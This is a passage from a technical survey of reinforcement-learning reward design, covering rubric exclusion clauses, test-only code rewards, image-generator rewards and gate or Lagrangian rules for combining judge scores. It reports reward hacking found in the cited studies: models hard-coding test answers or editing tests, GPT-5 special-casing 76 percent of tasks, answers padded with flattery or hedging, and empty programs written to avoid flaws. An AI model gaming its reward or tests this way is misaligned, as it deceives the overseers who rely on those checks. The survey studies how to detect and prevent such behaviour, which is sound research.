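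Later work has focused on avoiding this loss. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, trained one model to solve problems and a second to rewrite the solutions in a form that a weaker model could check. Accuracy was 57.0 percent before rewriting and 56.9 percent after. They observed that the rewritten solutions were shorter and more structured, but did not test them on people. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the timed test with newer models, so the main human evidence still comes from one model family and one kind of problem.

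Newer reasoning models often write out their reasoning separately from the answer, and developers can hide it from the judge. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a judge that ranked answers without seeing the reasoning behind them. The developers also added a reward for shorter reasoning. When they rewarded the shortest reasoning, its length fell to zero. A gentler design, which pulled the length towards a target, shortened the reasoning by 60 percent but lowered the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, by more than 25 points.

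The hidden reasoning disappeared because another part of the reward favoured removing it, so this isn't evidence that hiding a quality from the judge is enough to reduce it. But the judge never saw the reasoning, so losing it could lower the judge's score only by making the answers worse.

### Training with part of the rubric removed

A few studies have trained the same model on different parts of a rubric, which is the closest thing to testing a rubric with and without an exclusion clause. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) trained three versions of Qwen3-4B to write research plans, one using general guidelines, one using criteria specific to each prompt, and one using both. Held-out judges compared the version trained on both with each of the others on machine-learning topics.

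| Judged on | Wins for both sets over general only | Wins for both sets over specific only |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 63.4% | 69.1% |
| Addressing the requirements | 88.0% | 89.7% |
| Soundness | 85.3% | 90.3% |
| Feasibility | 16.2% | 28.6% |

Removing either set of criteria made the plans worse overall but more feasible. A longer rubric may push the policy towards more ambitious plans, because each added part earns credit but also makes the plan harder to carry out. The experiment can't trace the change to any one omitted quality, because each set contains many criteria. It also compares the three trained policies only with each other, so it doesn't show whether training made their plans more or less feasible than the starting model's.

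In the same study, removing the KL penalty improved results after a certain amount of training. With the penalty, plans got worse on some guidelines as training went on, including the requirement that the solution be detailed and specific. A KL penalty therefore doesn't reliably preserve every quality.

*Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) compared training on factual criteria alone with training on the full rubric. Plain GRPO scored 53.5 with the factual criteria and 53.7 with the full rubric, while the paper's own training method scored 55.2 and 55.8. The other criteria hardly affected these scores. But the scores are overall benchmark results and don't measure the qualities that the shorter rubric left out, so a policy could have become much harder to read without changing them.

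A simple, direct test would compare two rubrics that differ only in the exclusion clause, using the same starting model, prompts and judge in every run. It would measure the excluded quality separately before and after training, with several random seeds per rubric to rule out chance drift.

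## Code: rewards for passing tests and the quality of the program

When developers train a model to write code, the reward usually comes from unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the right answers. The tests don't examine the program's text, so clear names, safe handling of user input and a small, reviewable change add nothing to the reward. Speed counts only if the tests have a time limit. These are all cases of omission. An LLM judge told to assess only function, as in the 0-to-5 prompt described earlier, does process the code's text, so style may affect its score. No published study appears to have trained a code model on such a judge and then measured the style of its programs.

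There is also little evidence on test-only rewards. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve LLM-written code beyond correctness. Of the 124 that trained a model, 114 measured correctness, but only 15 measured any quality other than the one they aimed to improve. Two studies give usable numbers from before and after reinforcement learning on a correctness-only reward. One measured security and type checks, and the other measured the size of a change. Both used Qwen2.5-Coder models with at most 7 billion parameters on short programs, and neither measured readability.

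### Security and type checks

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, trained models of three sizes with PPO, a predecessor of GRPO. In one version of the training, the reward for a program that ran was the share of unit tests it passed. They then gave the trained models new tasks and checked the resulting programs with static analysis, which inspects code without running it. The SafeSQL tasks test for SQL injection, an attack in which a user types database commands into an input field. SecCodePLT+ covers 17 kinds of security flaw. On APPS+, a set of algorithm problems, the tool MyPy checks for missing or inconsistent type annotations, which is a narrow measure of maintainability.

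On SafeSQL, test-only training raised the share of tasks on which the 7B model passed all tests from 64.7 to 87.1 percent, but the share of its programs without injection flaws fell from 88.2 to 5.9 percent. The losses were much smaller on the other two sets, from 39.0 to 34.8 percent on SecCodePLT+ and from 15.8 to 15.0 percent on APPS+.

These totals include both working and broken programs. Yao and colleagues also report how many tasks passed both checks. Dividing that number by the number that passed the tests gives the share of working programs that were also clean, which the table shows before and after test-only training.

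| Task set | 0.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeSQL | 49% → 3% | 45% → 7% | 91% → 4% |
| SecCodePLT+ | 29% → 12% | 39% → 27% | 37% → 37% |
| APPS+ | 25% → 30% | 20% → 20% | 18% → 18% |

The results on APPS+, and those for the 7B model on SecCodePLT+, look much like what the KL formula predicts for a quality that doesn't affect the reward. The formula applies to one prompt at a time, so a match in the totals is only suggestive.

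The SafeSQL result is different because a change in the mix of right and wrong programs can't explain it. The 7B model wrote a working and safe program for 50 of the 85 tasks before training and for 3 afterwards. Only 11 tasks lacked a working program after training, so on at least 36 tasks the model went from safe code to unsafe code that still worked.

All three models finished with nearly the same results on SafeSQL despite starting far apart, so chance drift is unlikely. Perhaps training favoured the easiest form of correct answer, as in Dymetman's small experiment. An unsafe program pastes the user's input directly into the query, while a safe one puts placeholders in the query and passes the input separately. The safe version is hardly any longer, so competition for space seems an unlikely cause. Yao and colleagues did not test for a cause.

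### The size of a repair

A good bug fix usually changes only the faulty lines, because somebody has to review every changed line. *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train models to repair programs in Python and Verilog, a hardware design language. One version of the reward depended only on whether the repair was correct. Another gave correct repairs slightly less reward when they changed more lines. Training used the same data and number of steps for both versions.

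In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of repairs that passed the tests. The second is the percentage that passed and changed no more than the reference fix did.

| Language and model | Starting model | Correctness only | With edit penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, 3B | 53.8 / 33.7 | 80.5 / 34.3 | 79.1 / 68.0 |
| Python, 7B | 86.3 / 60.7 | 89.8 / 47.4 | 91.2 / 81.6 |
| Verilog, 3B | 45.9 / 34.1 | 47.9 / 18.6 | 52.6 / 37.4 |
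| Verilog, 7B | 57.4 / 36.7 | 68.4 / 8.5 | 68.7 / 68.1 |

After training, the share of passing repairs that were minimal fell from 63 to 43 percent for the 3B model on Python and from 64 to 12 percent for the 7B model on Verilog. The 3B model's share fell even though its second number did not, because it passed far more tests than before.

One Python problem was to round a number to the nearest integer, with halves rounded away from zero. The buggy function handled its input carefully but had two rounding directions swapped. The model trained only on correctness replaced the function with a shorter one that had new errors, while the model trained with the edit penalty changed the two faulty lines.

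The habit also carried over to a language the model had not trained on. After correctness-only training on Python, a model's pass rate on Verilog fell from 57.1 to 48.8 percent, and its rate of minimal correct repairs fell from 36.4 to 10.9 percent.

The pass rate was higher with the edit penalty in three of the four settings and 1.5 points lower in the fourth. The penalty should have lowered the pass rate if small edits competed with correctness for a shared resource. Ke and colleagues think the model trained only for correctness learned to make large changes until it hit a correct solution, without locating the bug. If so, the rewriting was a side effect of how the model learned to pass, and nothing in the reward discouraged it.

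### Speed

The available comparisons don't show whether training only on tests makes programs slower. In *RLPF* (2026), 36.6 percent of the correct programs from a model trained only on correctness failed to beat a baseline running time, compared with 15.0 percent for a model whose reward included performance. The paper compares two trained models, so the correctness-only model may still write faster code than it did before training.

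*GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) suggests that code can become faster without a reward for speed. Some of the models it trained moved towards more efficient code and used more built-in functions, even where their gains in correctness were modest. This finding is based on reading sample solutions, and their running time was not measured.

### What a quality term costs in tests passed

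Yao and colleagues also trained models on a weighted average of the test score and the static-analysis result. For the 7B model, the clean share of all programs rose to 100 percent on SafeSQL, 83 percent on SecCodePLT+ and 92 percent on APPS+. Compared with test-only training, its pass rate was 1.2 points lower on SafeSQL (one task out of 85), 2.4 points lower on SecCodePLT+ and unchanged on APPS+. The smallest model's pass rate was 14.6 points lower on SecCodePLT+ but 5.6 points higher on APPS+. The same detectors supplied the reward and the final measurement, so the quality gains may be partly specific to those detectors.

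Rewarding only quality creates the opposite problem, because the reward then omits whether the program works. In an early experiment, the model learned to write empty programs or only comments, which contain no flaws. In the main experiments, the 0.5B model's pass rate on APPS+ fell from 19.7 to 4.4 percent. The 7B model's pass rate fell only from 59.0 to 56.5 percent on APPS+ and rose slightly on SecCodePLT+.

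In the best Python setting reported by Ke and colleagues, the edit penalty took at most 5 percent off the reward of a correct repair, and it applied only when at least 80 percent of the repairs in a group were correct. GRPO's rescaling probably gave the penalty much more weight in groups where every repair was correct. Raising the maximum penalty to 25 percent lowered the 7B model's pass rate from 91.2 to 88.8 percent, slightly below the 89.8 percent it reached with no penalty.

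*CROCODIL* (Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) multiplied the test score by a score for small edits, so a tiny edit that fails the tests gets little reward. This halved the size of the edits that Olmo3 7B made to Rust code. Olmo3 7B's pass rates improved on code written by each of the four other models in the study, but not on its own code. Speed may be harder to add without losing correctness. In *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* (2025), GRPO with a reward for both correctness and efficiency made programs faster, but correctness fell noticeably late in training. RLOO, a similar algorithm, improved speed more slowly but preserved correctness better.

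Kadam's results give a reason to doubt gains measured with the same tools that set the reward. Kadam trained two Gemma 4 models with GRPO, rewarding programs that passed the tests and drew no warnings from code analyzers, and compared them with the untrained models. Each model wrote four programs per task, and a ranker picked one. Training gave a clear advantage on the analyzers' own warning counts, but not on code complexity, an LLM judge's rating of readability and maintainability, or security tests that ran the code. The effect on correctness was inconsistent. On HumanEval+, an older benchmark, the pass rate fell 5.7 points for one model and rose 6.5 points for the other, and on recent programming contests neither model's pass rate changed significantly.

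A rubric judge could cover more than an analyzer does. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had a model explore a code repository and write a rubric for each bug, with criteria for keeping the edit small as well as for fixing the problem. Using these rubrics to choose among 16 attempts by Qwen3-Coder solved 54.2 percent of problems, compared with 39.6 percent for a random choice. So a rubric that also scores the scope of an edit can still pick out working code. Raghavendra and colleagues have not used the rubrics as a training reward, and they expect reward hacking to be among the difficulties.

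### What maintainers would merge

Studies of finished models show a wide gap between passing tests and writing code that people accept. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects, graded by automated tests. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three of those projects to review 296 AI-written changes without knowing who had written them. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had merged, and accepted 68 percent of them. After adjusting for that strictness, METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models' merge rate was 24 percentage points below their benchmark score.

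Maintainers rejected changes for poor code quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's standards, but also for breaking other code or not solving the problem. Unlike human contributors, the AI agents had no chance to respond to feedback, and the newest model was from 2025. Among models with similar purposes, GPT-5 wrote code of substantially lower quality than Anthropic's models did, and the step from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality.

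Newer models still change too much code. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) describe a bug that could be fixed by changing one line. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, mostly checks and data handling that no test required. The models could make smaller edits but did not do so by default. Across 50 model settings, asking the model to keep as much of the original code as possible cut the average excess edit by about a third and raised the pass rate by 2.3 points.

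Neither study can show that test-only rewards caused the gap, because the models' style has many other influences, including the code in the pretraining data and later training on human preferences. Separating these influences would require comparing versions of the same model from before and after reinforcement learning on code.

### Cheating on the tests

Cheating on the tests is a different problem. A model might recognize the test inputs and return stored answers, or edit the test so that it always passes. The program then doesn't do what the user asked, so it fails on correctness, which the reward was supposed to measure. Kadam cites a benchmark built to detect such special-casing, on which GPT-5 cheated in 76 percent of tasks.

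Tests can also accept wrong programs without cheating, because they check too little. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), one extra test for a single problem rejected about another 7 percent of the solutions that the source dataset had labelled correct, and manual inspection confirmed that the test had exposed real bugs.

Better or hidden tests can catch both of these failures, but they would miss an injection flaw or a needlessly large edit unless someone wrote a test for it. Yao and Ke and their colleagues measured losses of this second kind. Their models passed more tests on tasks kept out of training, so memorizing answers to the training tasks can't explain the gains.

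## Images: prompt-matching rewards and visual quality

Rewards for image generators usually measure either how well an image matches its prompt or how good it looks, because different tools suit the two tasks. An object detector can count giraffes but can't rate the lighting. Preference models such as PickScore and HPS learn from people's choices between pairs of images, so their scores reflect both prompt matching and visual quality. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) points out that these models combine everything into one score, which can fail to reflect a wrong count or a missing detail.

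Separate scores avoid this problem, but each then measures only prompt matching or only visual quality. Sometimes the judge is told to ignore the other quality, as in CanvasAgent, where the aesthetic judge must ignore whether the content is correct. More often, a prompt-matching reward simply omits visual quality. No published study seems to have trained an image generator on a judge told to ignore visual quality and then measured that quality, so most of the evidence comes from rewards that omit it.

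### Applying GRPO to an image generator

Many current generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5, use flow matching, which turns random noise into an image over a few dozen steps. At each step, a neural network predicts a velocity, the direction in which to move every pixel or latent value. The starting noise determines the result. This is a problem for GRPO, which needs randomness to explore and a probability for every step it reinforces.

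*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) solved this by adding fresh noise at each step and correcting the velocity so that the overall distribution of images stays the same. Each step then becomes a draw from a bell curve centred on the network's prediction, so its probability is easy to calculate. The rest works as it does for text, with one reward for each finished image. Generating training images in 10 steps instead of the usual 40 made training more than four times faster.

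The KL penalty also becomes simple. At each step it is proportional to

‖v(x, t) − v₀(x, t)‖²

where v is the velocity that the trained model predicts for the partly finished image x at time t, and v₀ is the starting model's prediction.

### Training for object counts and rendered text

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on two prompt-matching tasks. For counting prompts, the reward was

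r = 1 − |N_gen − N_ref| / N_ref

where N_gen is the number of objects that a detector finds and N_ref is the number in the prompt. Three giraffes instead of four earn 0.75. Prompts about colour or position gave part of the reward for the right count and the rest for the right colour or place. In the second task, the model had to draw a sign with given words on it, and the reward fell with the number of character edits needed to correct the sign.

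Both rewards omit visual quality, and programs compute them instead of an LLM judge. Quality still has some effect, since a giraffe has to be clear enough for the detector to recognise it.

To check for losses in quality, the team generated images for DrawBench, a separate set of varied prompts, and scored them with models that were not used in these rewards. DeQA rates technical image quality, Aesthetic Score rates attractiveness, and ImageReward predicts human preference.

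| Training | Task score | DeQA | Aesthetic Score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 objects, 0.59 text | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 |
| Objects, no KL penalty | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 |
| Objects, KL penalty | 0.95 | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 |
| Text, no KL penalty | 0.93 | 3.66 | 5.13 | 0.58 |
| Text, KL penalty | 0.92 | 4.06 | 5.32 | 0.95 |

Without the penalty, visual quality fell on both tasks, even for prompts unlike those in training. With it, DeQA hardly moved and the task scores were practically the same. The resource models fit this case badly, because if visual finish and correct counts competed for a shared resource, protecting the finish should have lowered counting accuracy. A better explanation is that many correct images earn the same reward whether they look good or ugly, and without the penalty nothing kept the model near the good-looking ones.

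The KL penalty worked much better here than in the medical runs, where a penalty strong enough to protect the answers also stopped the policy from learning. However, it made training take longer to reach the same reward, and Liu and colleagues still saw occasional reward hacking on certain prompts.

A third run used PickScore as the reward, which already responds to how an image looks. The DeQA score stayed at 4.16 even without the KL penalty, but diversity collapsed, and different starting noise produced nearly identical pictures in a single style. PickScore rates one image at a time, so it lacks the information to judge variety, which makes this a case of withheld information. The KL penalty prevented the collapse.

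### Deformed objects that rewards overlook

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, January 2026) compared several rewards on the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of the image generator Janus-Pro. Each reward changed the images in a different way.

| Reward | What it scores | Drift in the images |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | Human preference, especially looks | Vivid backgrounds, over-saturated colour, less accurate objects |
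| Grounding DINO | Objects that a detector can find | Simple scenes centred on the object, less variety and realism |
| ORM | A fine-tuned model's verdict on prompt match | Much the same as Grounding DINO |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | Both | Still over-saturated and unrealistic |

All four runs also produced structural faults, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To test whether the rewards could have discouraged these faults, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images. Each pair came from the same prompt, and people labeled one image as sound and the other as faulty.

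Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, and ORM did so in 149. A tie gives GRPO no signal to favour the sound image. HPS never tied, but it scored the sound image higher in only 108 pairs, little better than chance. For the two prompt-matching rewards, these faults are an imperfect case of omission. In the 59 pairs where Grounding DINO's scores differed, it scored the sound image higher 46 times, presumably because a badly deformed object is harder to detect.

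The same test casts doubt on some common measures of quality. DeQA chose the sound image in 104 of the 202 pairs, and Aesthetic Score in only 84. The steady DeQA scores in *Flow-GRPO* therefore don't rule out deformed objects.

Hong and colleagues built a reward, ArtifactReward, to detect flaws that the earlier rewards missed. They asked a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether an image contained unintentional artifacts, and used an automatic search with about 200 labelled images to refine the question's wording. The reward is the probability that the model answers "no". It chose the sound image in 161 of the pairs. The team then retrained the generators with ArtifactReward added to each of the earlier rewards. GPT-4o rated the images' realism on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require world knowledge.

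| Reward | 1B model | 1B with ArtifactReward | 7B model | 7B with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.36 | | 0.55 | |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

ArtifactReward raised realism in all eight comparisons. Ratings of how well the images fit their prompts rose in seven and stayed level in the eighth. But attractiveness fell wherever the reward included HPS, for example from 0.61 to 0.55 on the smaller model. Hong and colleagues attribute this to less exaggerated colour.

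The columns without ArtifactReward are less alarming than the paper's text. Training on Grounding DINO alone raised realism on the smaller model and lowered it slightly on the larger one, while ORM raised it on both. The same reward can therefore raise or lower a quality it omits. The measures also disagreed on the smaller model during training with Grounding DINO, where DeQA and Aesthetic Score fell while GPT-4o's ratings of realism and attractiveness rose. None of the original rewards meaningfully raised the ArtifactReward score during training, which suggests that prompt-matching rewards did little to remove structural faults, many of which the generator may have made from the start.

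ArtifactReward's refined prompt has its own exclusion clause: "Disregard any deliberate artistic styles or intentional surreal elements." This exclusion by instruction is sensible, because the judge might otherwise count a cubist portrait as a deformed face. In principle, a generator could exploit the clause by making its faults look deliberate.

Another option is to put a quality condition in the prompt-matching question. In *Test-time Scaling of Diffusions with Flow Maps*, Sabour, Albergo and colleagues (2025) asked a vision-language model whether the prompt was a correct caption for the image, and told it to answer no if the image was blurry or pixelated. They used the answers to steer generation without training the generator. Even so, they found that the questions had to be detailed enough to stop the search from exploiting loopholes.

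### Measuring drift in colour and brightness

Over-saturated colour also appears in later work. In *iADD*, Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues (2026) found that pictures from two existing training methods, DDPO and B²-DiffuRL, became more cartoonish and saturated as the reward rose, and gave the prompt "a dog washing dishes" as an example. They measured alignment with CLIP Score, which compares an image with its prompt and has no separate term for photographic style, so this looks like another case of omission.

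Training can also make images match their prompts less well. Kao and colleagues trained a generator on HPSv3, a newer preference model. After 500 steps, the generator added an unmentioned person to the picture when prompted for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. HPSv3 still gave the picture a high score. It had no instruction to ignore the prompt, and it was trained on prompt match as well as looks, so the fault is in how it weights the two, not in an exclusion.

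Kao and colleagues replaced the preference model with a weighted list of yes-or-no criteria, learned from 256 pairs of images that people had compared. A regression gives zero weight to criteria that don't help predict people's choices, which could create new omissions. For example, if nearly every image in the pairs is sharp, a sharpness criterion predicts nothing and gets zero weight, and a generator could later produce blurrier images without losing reward.

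Simple statistics can track such drift without relying on another judge. Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, computed five of them from the red, green and blue values of each pixel, R, G and B, on a scale from 0 to 1:

- brightness, the average of Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B
- saturation, the average of (max − min)/max, where max and min are the largest and smallest of the three values
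- contrast, the standard deviation of Y across the image
- whiteness, the average of the smallest of the three values
- colourfulness, which combines the spread and average size of the red–green and yellow–blue differences

A pure orange pixel with values (1, 0.5, 0) has brightness 0.59, saturation 1 and whiteness 0. A washed-out version, (1, 0.8, 0.6), has brightness 0.84, saturation 0.4 and whiteness 0.6. Vivid colour and excessive white are therefore separate kinds of drift, and a single statistic could miss one of them.

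Beltran-Velez and colleagues trained four generators on ImageReward with a KL penalty, using β values of 1, 0.1 and 0.025. They averaged image statistics over 3,000 images per model, using the same starting noise each time, and compared them with those of 3,000 real photographs from ImageNet. With a strong penalty, structural errors remained, such as a dog with a malformed face. With a weaker penalty, training corrected some of these errors but made the images noticeably brighter and whiter. ImageReward is a learned preference model without written criteria, so it omits brightness only in a loose sense. It seems to reward brightness, much as GPT-4o rewarded headings in Su's SimpleQA run.

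Real photographs matter as a reference because none of these statistics has a single best value. A rise in saturation may be an improvement if the starting model's images were too grey, and a cartoon generator would need a different reference. The statistics also can't detect structural errors such as a sixth finger, so they complement a judge of structure.

The same team reduced the drift by adding an earlier training stage, in which the reward was the output of a classifier trained to tell real photographs from generated ones. The classifier's only input was a summary of each image, a list of features from a separate vision model, so the reward could not depend on anything the summary left out. They prove that at the KL optimum, training changes how often each summary occurs, while images with the same summary keep their original proportions. This is the image version of the earlier result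 for equally rewarded answers. When the team then trained on ImageReward, the images came out less bright and white than they did without the extra stage, and they scored similarly or better on a held-out preference model.

### Training compared with picking the best of several images

Best-of-N selection draws N images from an untrained generator and keeps the one that a separate model, the picker, scores highest. The generator doesn't change, so a quality left out of the scoring can shift only if it correlates with the picker's choices. This makes best-of-N a useful baseline for judging what training does to such qualities.

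*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, November 2026) compared images from a public *Flow-GRPO* model, trained on the object reward with a small KL penalty, with the best of 16 images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, as picked by a vision-language model. It used 398 new prompts about objects, counts, colours and positions. The two sets of images scored about equally on PickScore and an aesthetic score. This supports the finding that average visual quality can survive prompt-matching training if there is a KL penalty.

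Two other omitted qualities did change. For each prompt, 32 images contained the equivalent of 3.1 clearly different ones after training, down from 4.3 before, so the penalty did not fully preserve diversity. Objects also shrank from an average of 30 percent of the image to 17 percent. This is better described as drift than as damage, because the reward does not explicitly favor small objects and a viewer might not mind them.

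Bhatnagar also tested how well two automatic judges agree with people. One was a vision-language model, and the other combined an object detector with the same kind of rules as the training reward. All the judges assessed only whether an image matched its prompt. The table gives the percentage of images that each judged correct, with differences calculated before rounding.

| Judged by | Best of 16 | Trained model | Difference |
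|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4 | 75.9 | −5.5 |
| Detector | 59.5 | 70.4 | −10.8 |
| Vision-language model | 77.1 | 76.6 | +0.5 |

Human raters scored the trained model 5.5 points higher than best-of-16 selection, and 6.5 points higher in a second check on new images. The gap was roughly twice as large under the detector's scores and absent under the vision-language model's. Relative to human ratings, each automated judge was more generous to the images that a similar model had helped produce. The detector accepted 90 percent of the trained model's correct images and 79 percent of the correct best-of-16 images. The vision-language judge accepted 35 percent of the wrong best-of-16 images, compared with 19 percent of the trained model's wrong ones. A vision-language model had also selected the best-of-16 images, and the judge tended to miss the same mistakes.

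A held-out judge of visual quality could fail in the same way if it resembles the reward. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the steady quality scores in the *Flow-GRPO* run on PickScore may partly reflect overlap between PickScore and the evaluation models. Bhatnagar recommends checking the selected images by hand.

In human evaluations, the trained model was 37 to 39 points ahead of best-of-16 with the same picker on prompts that specify a position, such as one object to the left of another. The two were about level on all other prompts. A separate run without the KL penalty was less accurate on the new prompts, so leaving the penalty out can hurt prompt match as well as visual quality.

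In a further experiment on 33 prompts, the trained model ran the first 8 of the 40 steps and the untrained model ran the other 32. The mixed images kept 89 percent of the gain in prompt match. When the untrained model went first, only 30 percent remained. Training thus acts mainly on the early steps, which set the layout. If texture and lighting depend more on the later steps, letting the untrained model finish each image might protect them. However, the 89 percent figure measures only prompt match, not how the mixed images look.

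## Adding a second judge for the excluded quality

A developer can keep an exclusion clause in the main judge's rubric and protect the excluded quality by adding a paired constraint judge, a second judge that checks only whether an answer meets a minimum standard for that quality. For example, the main judge might score correctness and ignore readability, while the second judge checks whether each answer is readable enough. Answers that fall below the minimum lose some or all of their reward, and the rest are rewarded only for correctness.

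The extra rewards for image artifacts and code quality in the earlier experiments worked differently, because developers added them to the main reward as bonuses. A paired judge also needs its own exclusion clause telling it to ignore whether the facts are right, which it may do only partly.

### Why a minimum differs from a bonus

Suppose a policy writes eight fully correct answers to one prompt, and the second judge rates their readability from 0.60 to 0.95. If the reward is correctness plus a tenth of the readability score, the eight rewards differ by at most 0.035. GRPO rescales them, so the most readable answer still gets an advantage of about +1.5 and the least readable about −1.5. The policy then learns to produce whatever the second judge rates highly, which might include headings on a two-word answer.

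With a minimum of 0.5, all eight answers get the same reward and every advantage is zero. If one answer fell below the minimum and got no reward, its advantage would be about −2.5 and the others' would be about +0.35. Training would push the policy away from unreadable answers without rewarding extra polish.

If the main judge still gives markdown higher scores despite its exclusion clause, training can keep adding headings even when every answer meets the readability check's minimum. Preventing this would also require an upper limit.

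### Rules for combining two scores

Let c be the correctness score and q the readability score, both between 0 and 1, and let τ be the minimum, or floor. The common rules are:

- weighted sum: R = w·c + (1 − w)·q
- product: R = c·q
- minimum of the two scores: R = min(c, q)
- gate, or veto: R = c if q ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise
- Lagrangian: R = c + λ·(q − τ), where λ changes during training

The table applies the four fixed rules to three invented answers.

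| Rule | A: c = 0.9, q = 0.2 | B: c = 0.8, q = 0.8 | C: c = 0.85, q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, w = 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.815 |
| Product | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.425 |
| Minimum of the two | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Gate at 0.5 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The weighted sum ranks A first, although A is barely readable. B overtakes A only if the weight on correctness drops below about 0.86. The other three rules put B ahead of A.

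C barely meets the readability floor but still beats B, because the gate gives no credit for readability above the floor. Whenever making an answer more readable makes it less correct, training with a gate pushes the policy towards the least readable answer that still passes. A developer who finds C too hard to read has to raise the floor.

The product and the minimum of the two scores both rank B above C, but they bring back some of the incentive to inflate style. With the product, raising B's readability from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.08 to the reward, as much as an equal gain in correctness. With the minimum, raising readability increases the reward only while readability is the lower score.

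A gate gives no credit for progress below the floor, so answers with readability of 0.1 and 0.45 both earn zero. If all eight answers in a group fail, the policy learns nothing from them. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) includes rules that give less credit for extra quality beyond a threshold. A simple version, R = c·min(1, q/τ), rewards progress up to the floor but not beyond it, and gives A 0.36, B 0.80 and C 0.85.

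The Lagrangian rule comes from a constrained problem, which is to make correctness as high as possible while average readability stays at or above τ. After each round of training, the trainer updates the multiplier λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(τ − q̄))

Here q̄ is the average readability of recent answers and η is a step size. The multiplier rises while the average is below the floor and falls while it is above, but never drops below zero. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes this as a standard approach to constrained training on human preferences, used together with a KL penalty.

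If τ = 0.5, η = 0.1, and the policy writes only answers like A, average readability is 0.2, so λ rises by 0.03 per round. B overtakes A when λ passes 1/6, which happens in the sixth round. If the policy then switched entirely to B, λ would start to fall and A would soon overtake B again. A real policy changes more gradually, but it can still oscillate. The same paper modifies the update to address this instability and proves that the final policy converges.

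With the Lagrangian rule, nobody has to guess the right weight in advance. *CAPO* (2026) compared adaptive multipliers with fixed penalties for AI agents. Fixed-penalty methods, including a GRPO baseline, failed to keep the constraints satisfied across domains, while the adaptive method moved the prompts into the permitted range. *CAPO* optimized the agents' prompts without changing the model's weights, so the result may not carry over to training.

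A floor on the average can also let bad answers through. A policy that writes A half the time and B half the time has an average readability of 0.5, yet half of its readers get an answer rated 0.2. A gate checks every answer, so it would reject each A.

### Gates and vetoes in training

No published experiment seems to have compared models trained with and without a second judge that enforces a minimum on a quality the first judge ignores. *MEMENTO* (2026) comes closest in design. It trains an agent to take notes while working through long texts, and grades the final answers with the SimpleQA prompt, which tells the judge to accept hedged answers if they contain the right one. After frequent reward hacking in early runs, the developers began to screen answers for hedging, ambiguity, special tokens and excessive length, using simple rules and a separate LLM judge call.

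Only answers that pass the screen reach the correctness judge. Passing also earns a fixed bonus, so an answer gains nothing by hedging less than the screen allows. The screen makes hedging affect the reward even though the correctness judge is instructed to ignore it.

A program can replace the second judge when the quality is easy to check. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) trains agents to produce files such as spreadsheets and Word documents. Its rubric-based scorer can read only the text, so a broken file may still earn partial credit, which is a case of withheld information. A validity check therefore multiplies the rubric score by 1 if the file is valid and by 0 if it isn't. The training reward kept improving in a run with this check, but in a run without it, the reward collapsed after step 40 and the policy's outputs became much more random. This suggests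 that the check made training more stable as well as closing a loophole.

Huang and colleagues used a veto against flattery and self-praise, which their earlier rubrics had not penalized. They looked through outputs with suspiciously high rewards, sorted the tricks into types, and wrote a new rubric to detect two of them. These are opening praise of the user's question, such as "This is a great question," and praise of the answer itself, such as a note calling it well structured. An answer with either feature scores zero, whatever its other merits.

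They report that the veto prevented sudden jumps in reward and allowed longer training, but they give no figures for a matched run without it. *CARE* (2026) writes the same rule as a formula that multiplies the ordinary rubric score by a series of pass-or-fail checks, so failing any one makes the reward zero.

The best comparison between a veto and a bonus comes from work on image generation. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained the generator FLUX.2-dev on a mix of human-preference and prompt-matching rewards. They examined 205 failures of the trained model and found that it repeatedly added unrequested, garbled text and drifted towards photorealism even when the prompt asked for another style.

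They then had a vision-language model look for these faults during training. If it found one, the image lost any above-average preference reward:

z̄ = z − v·max(z, 0)

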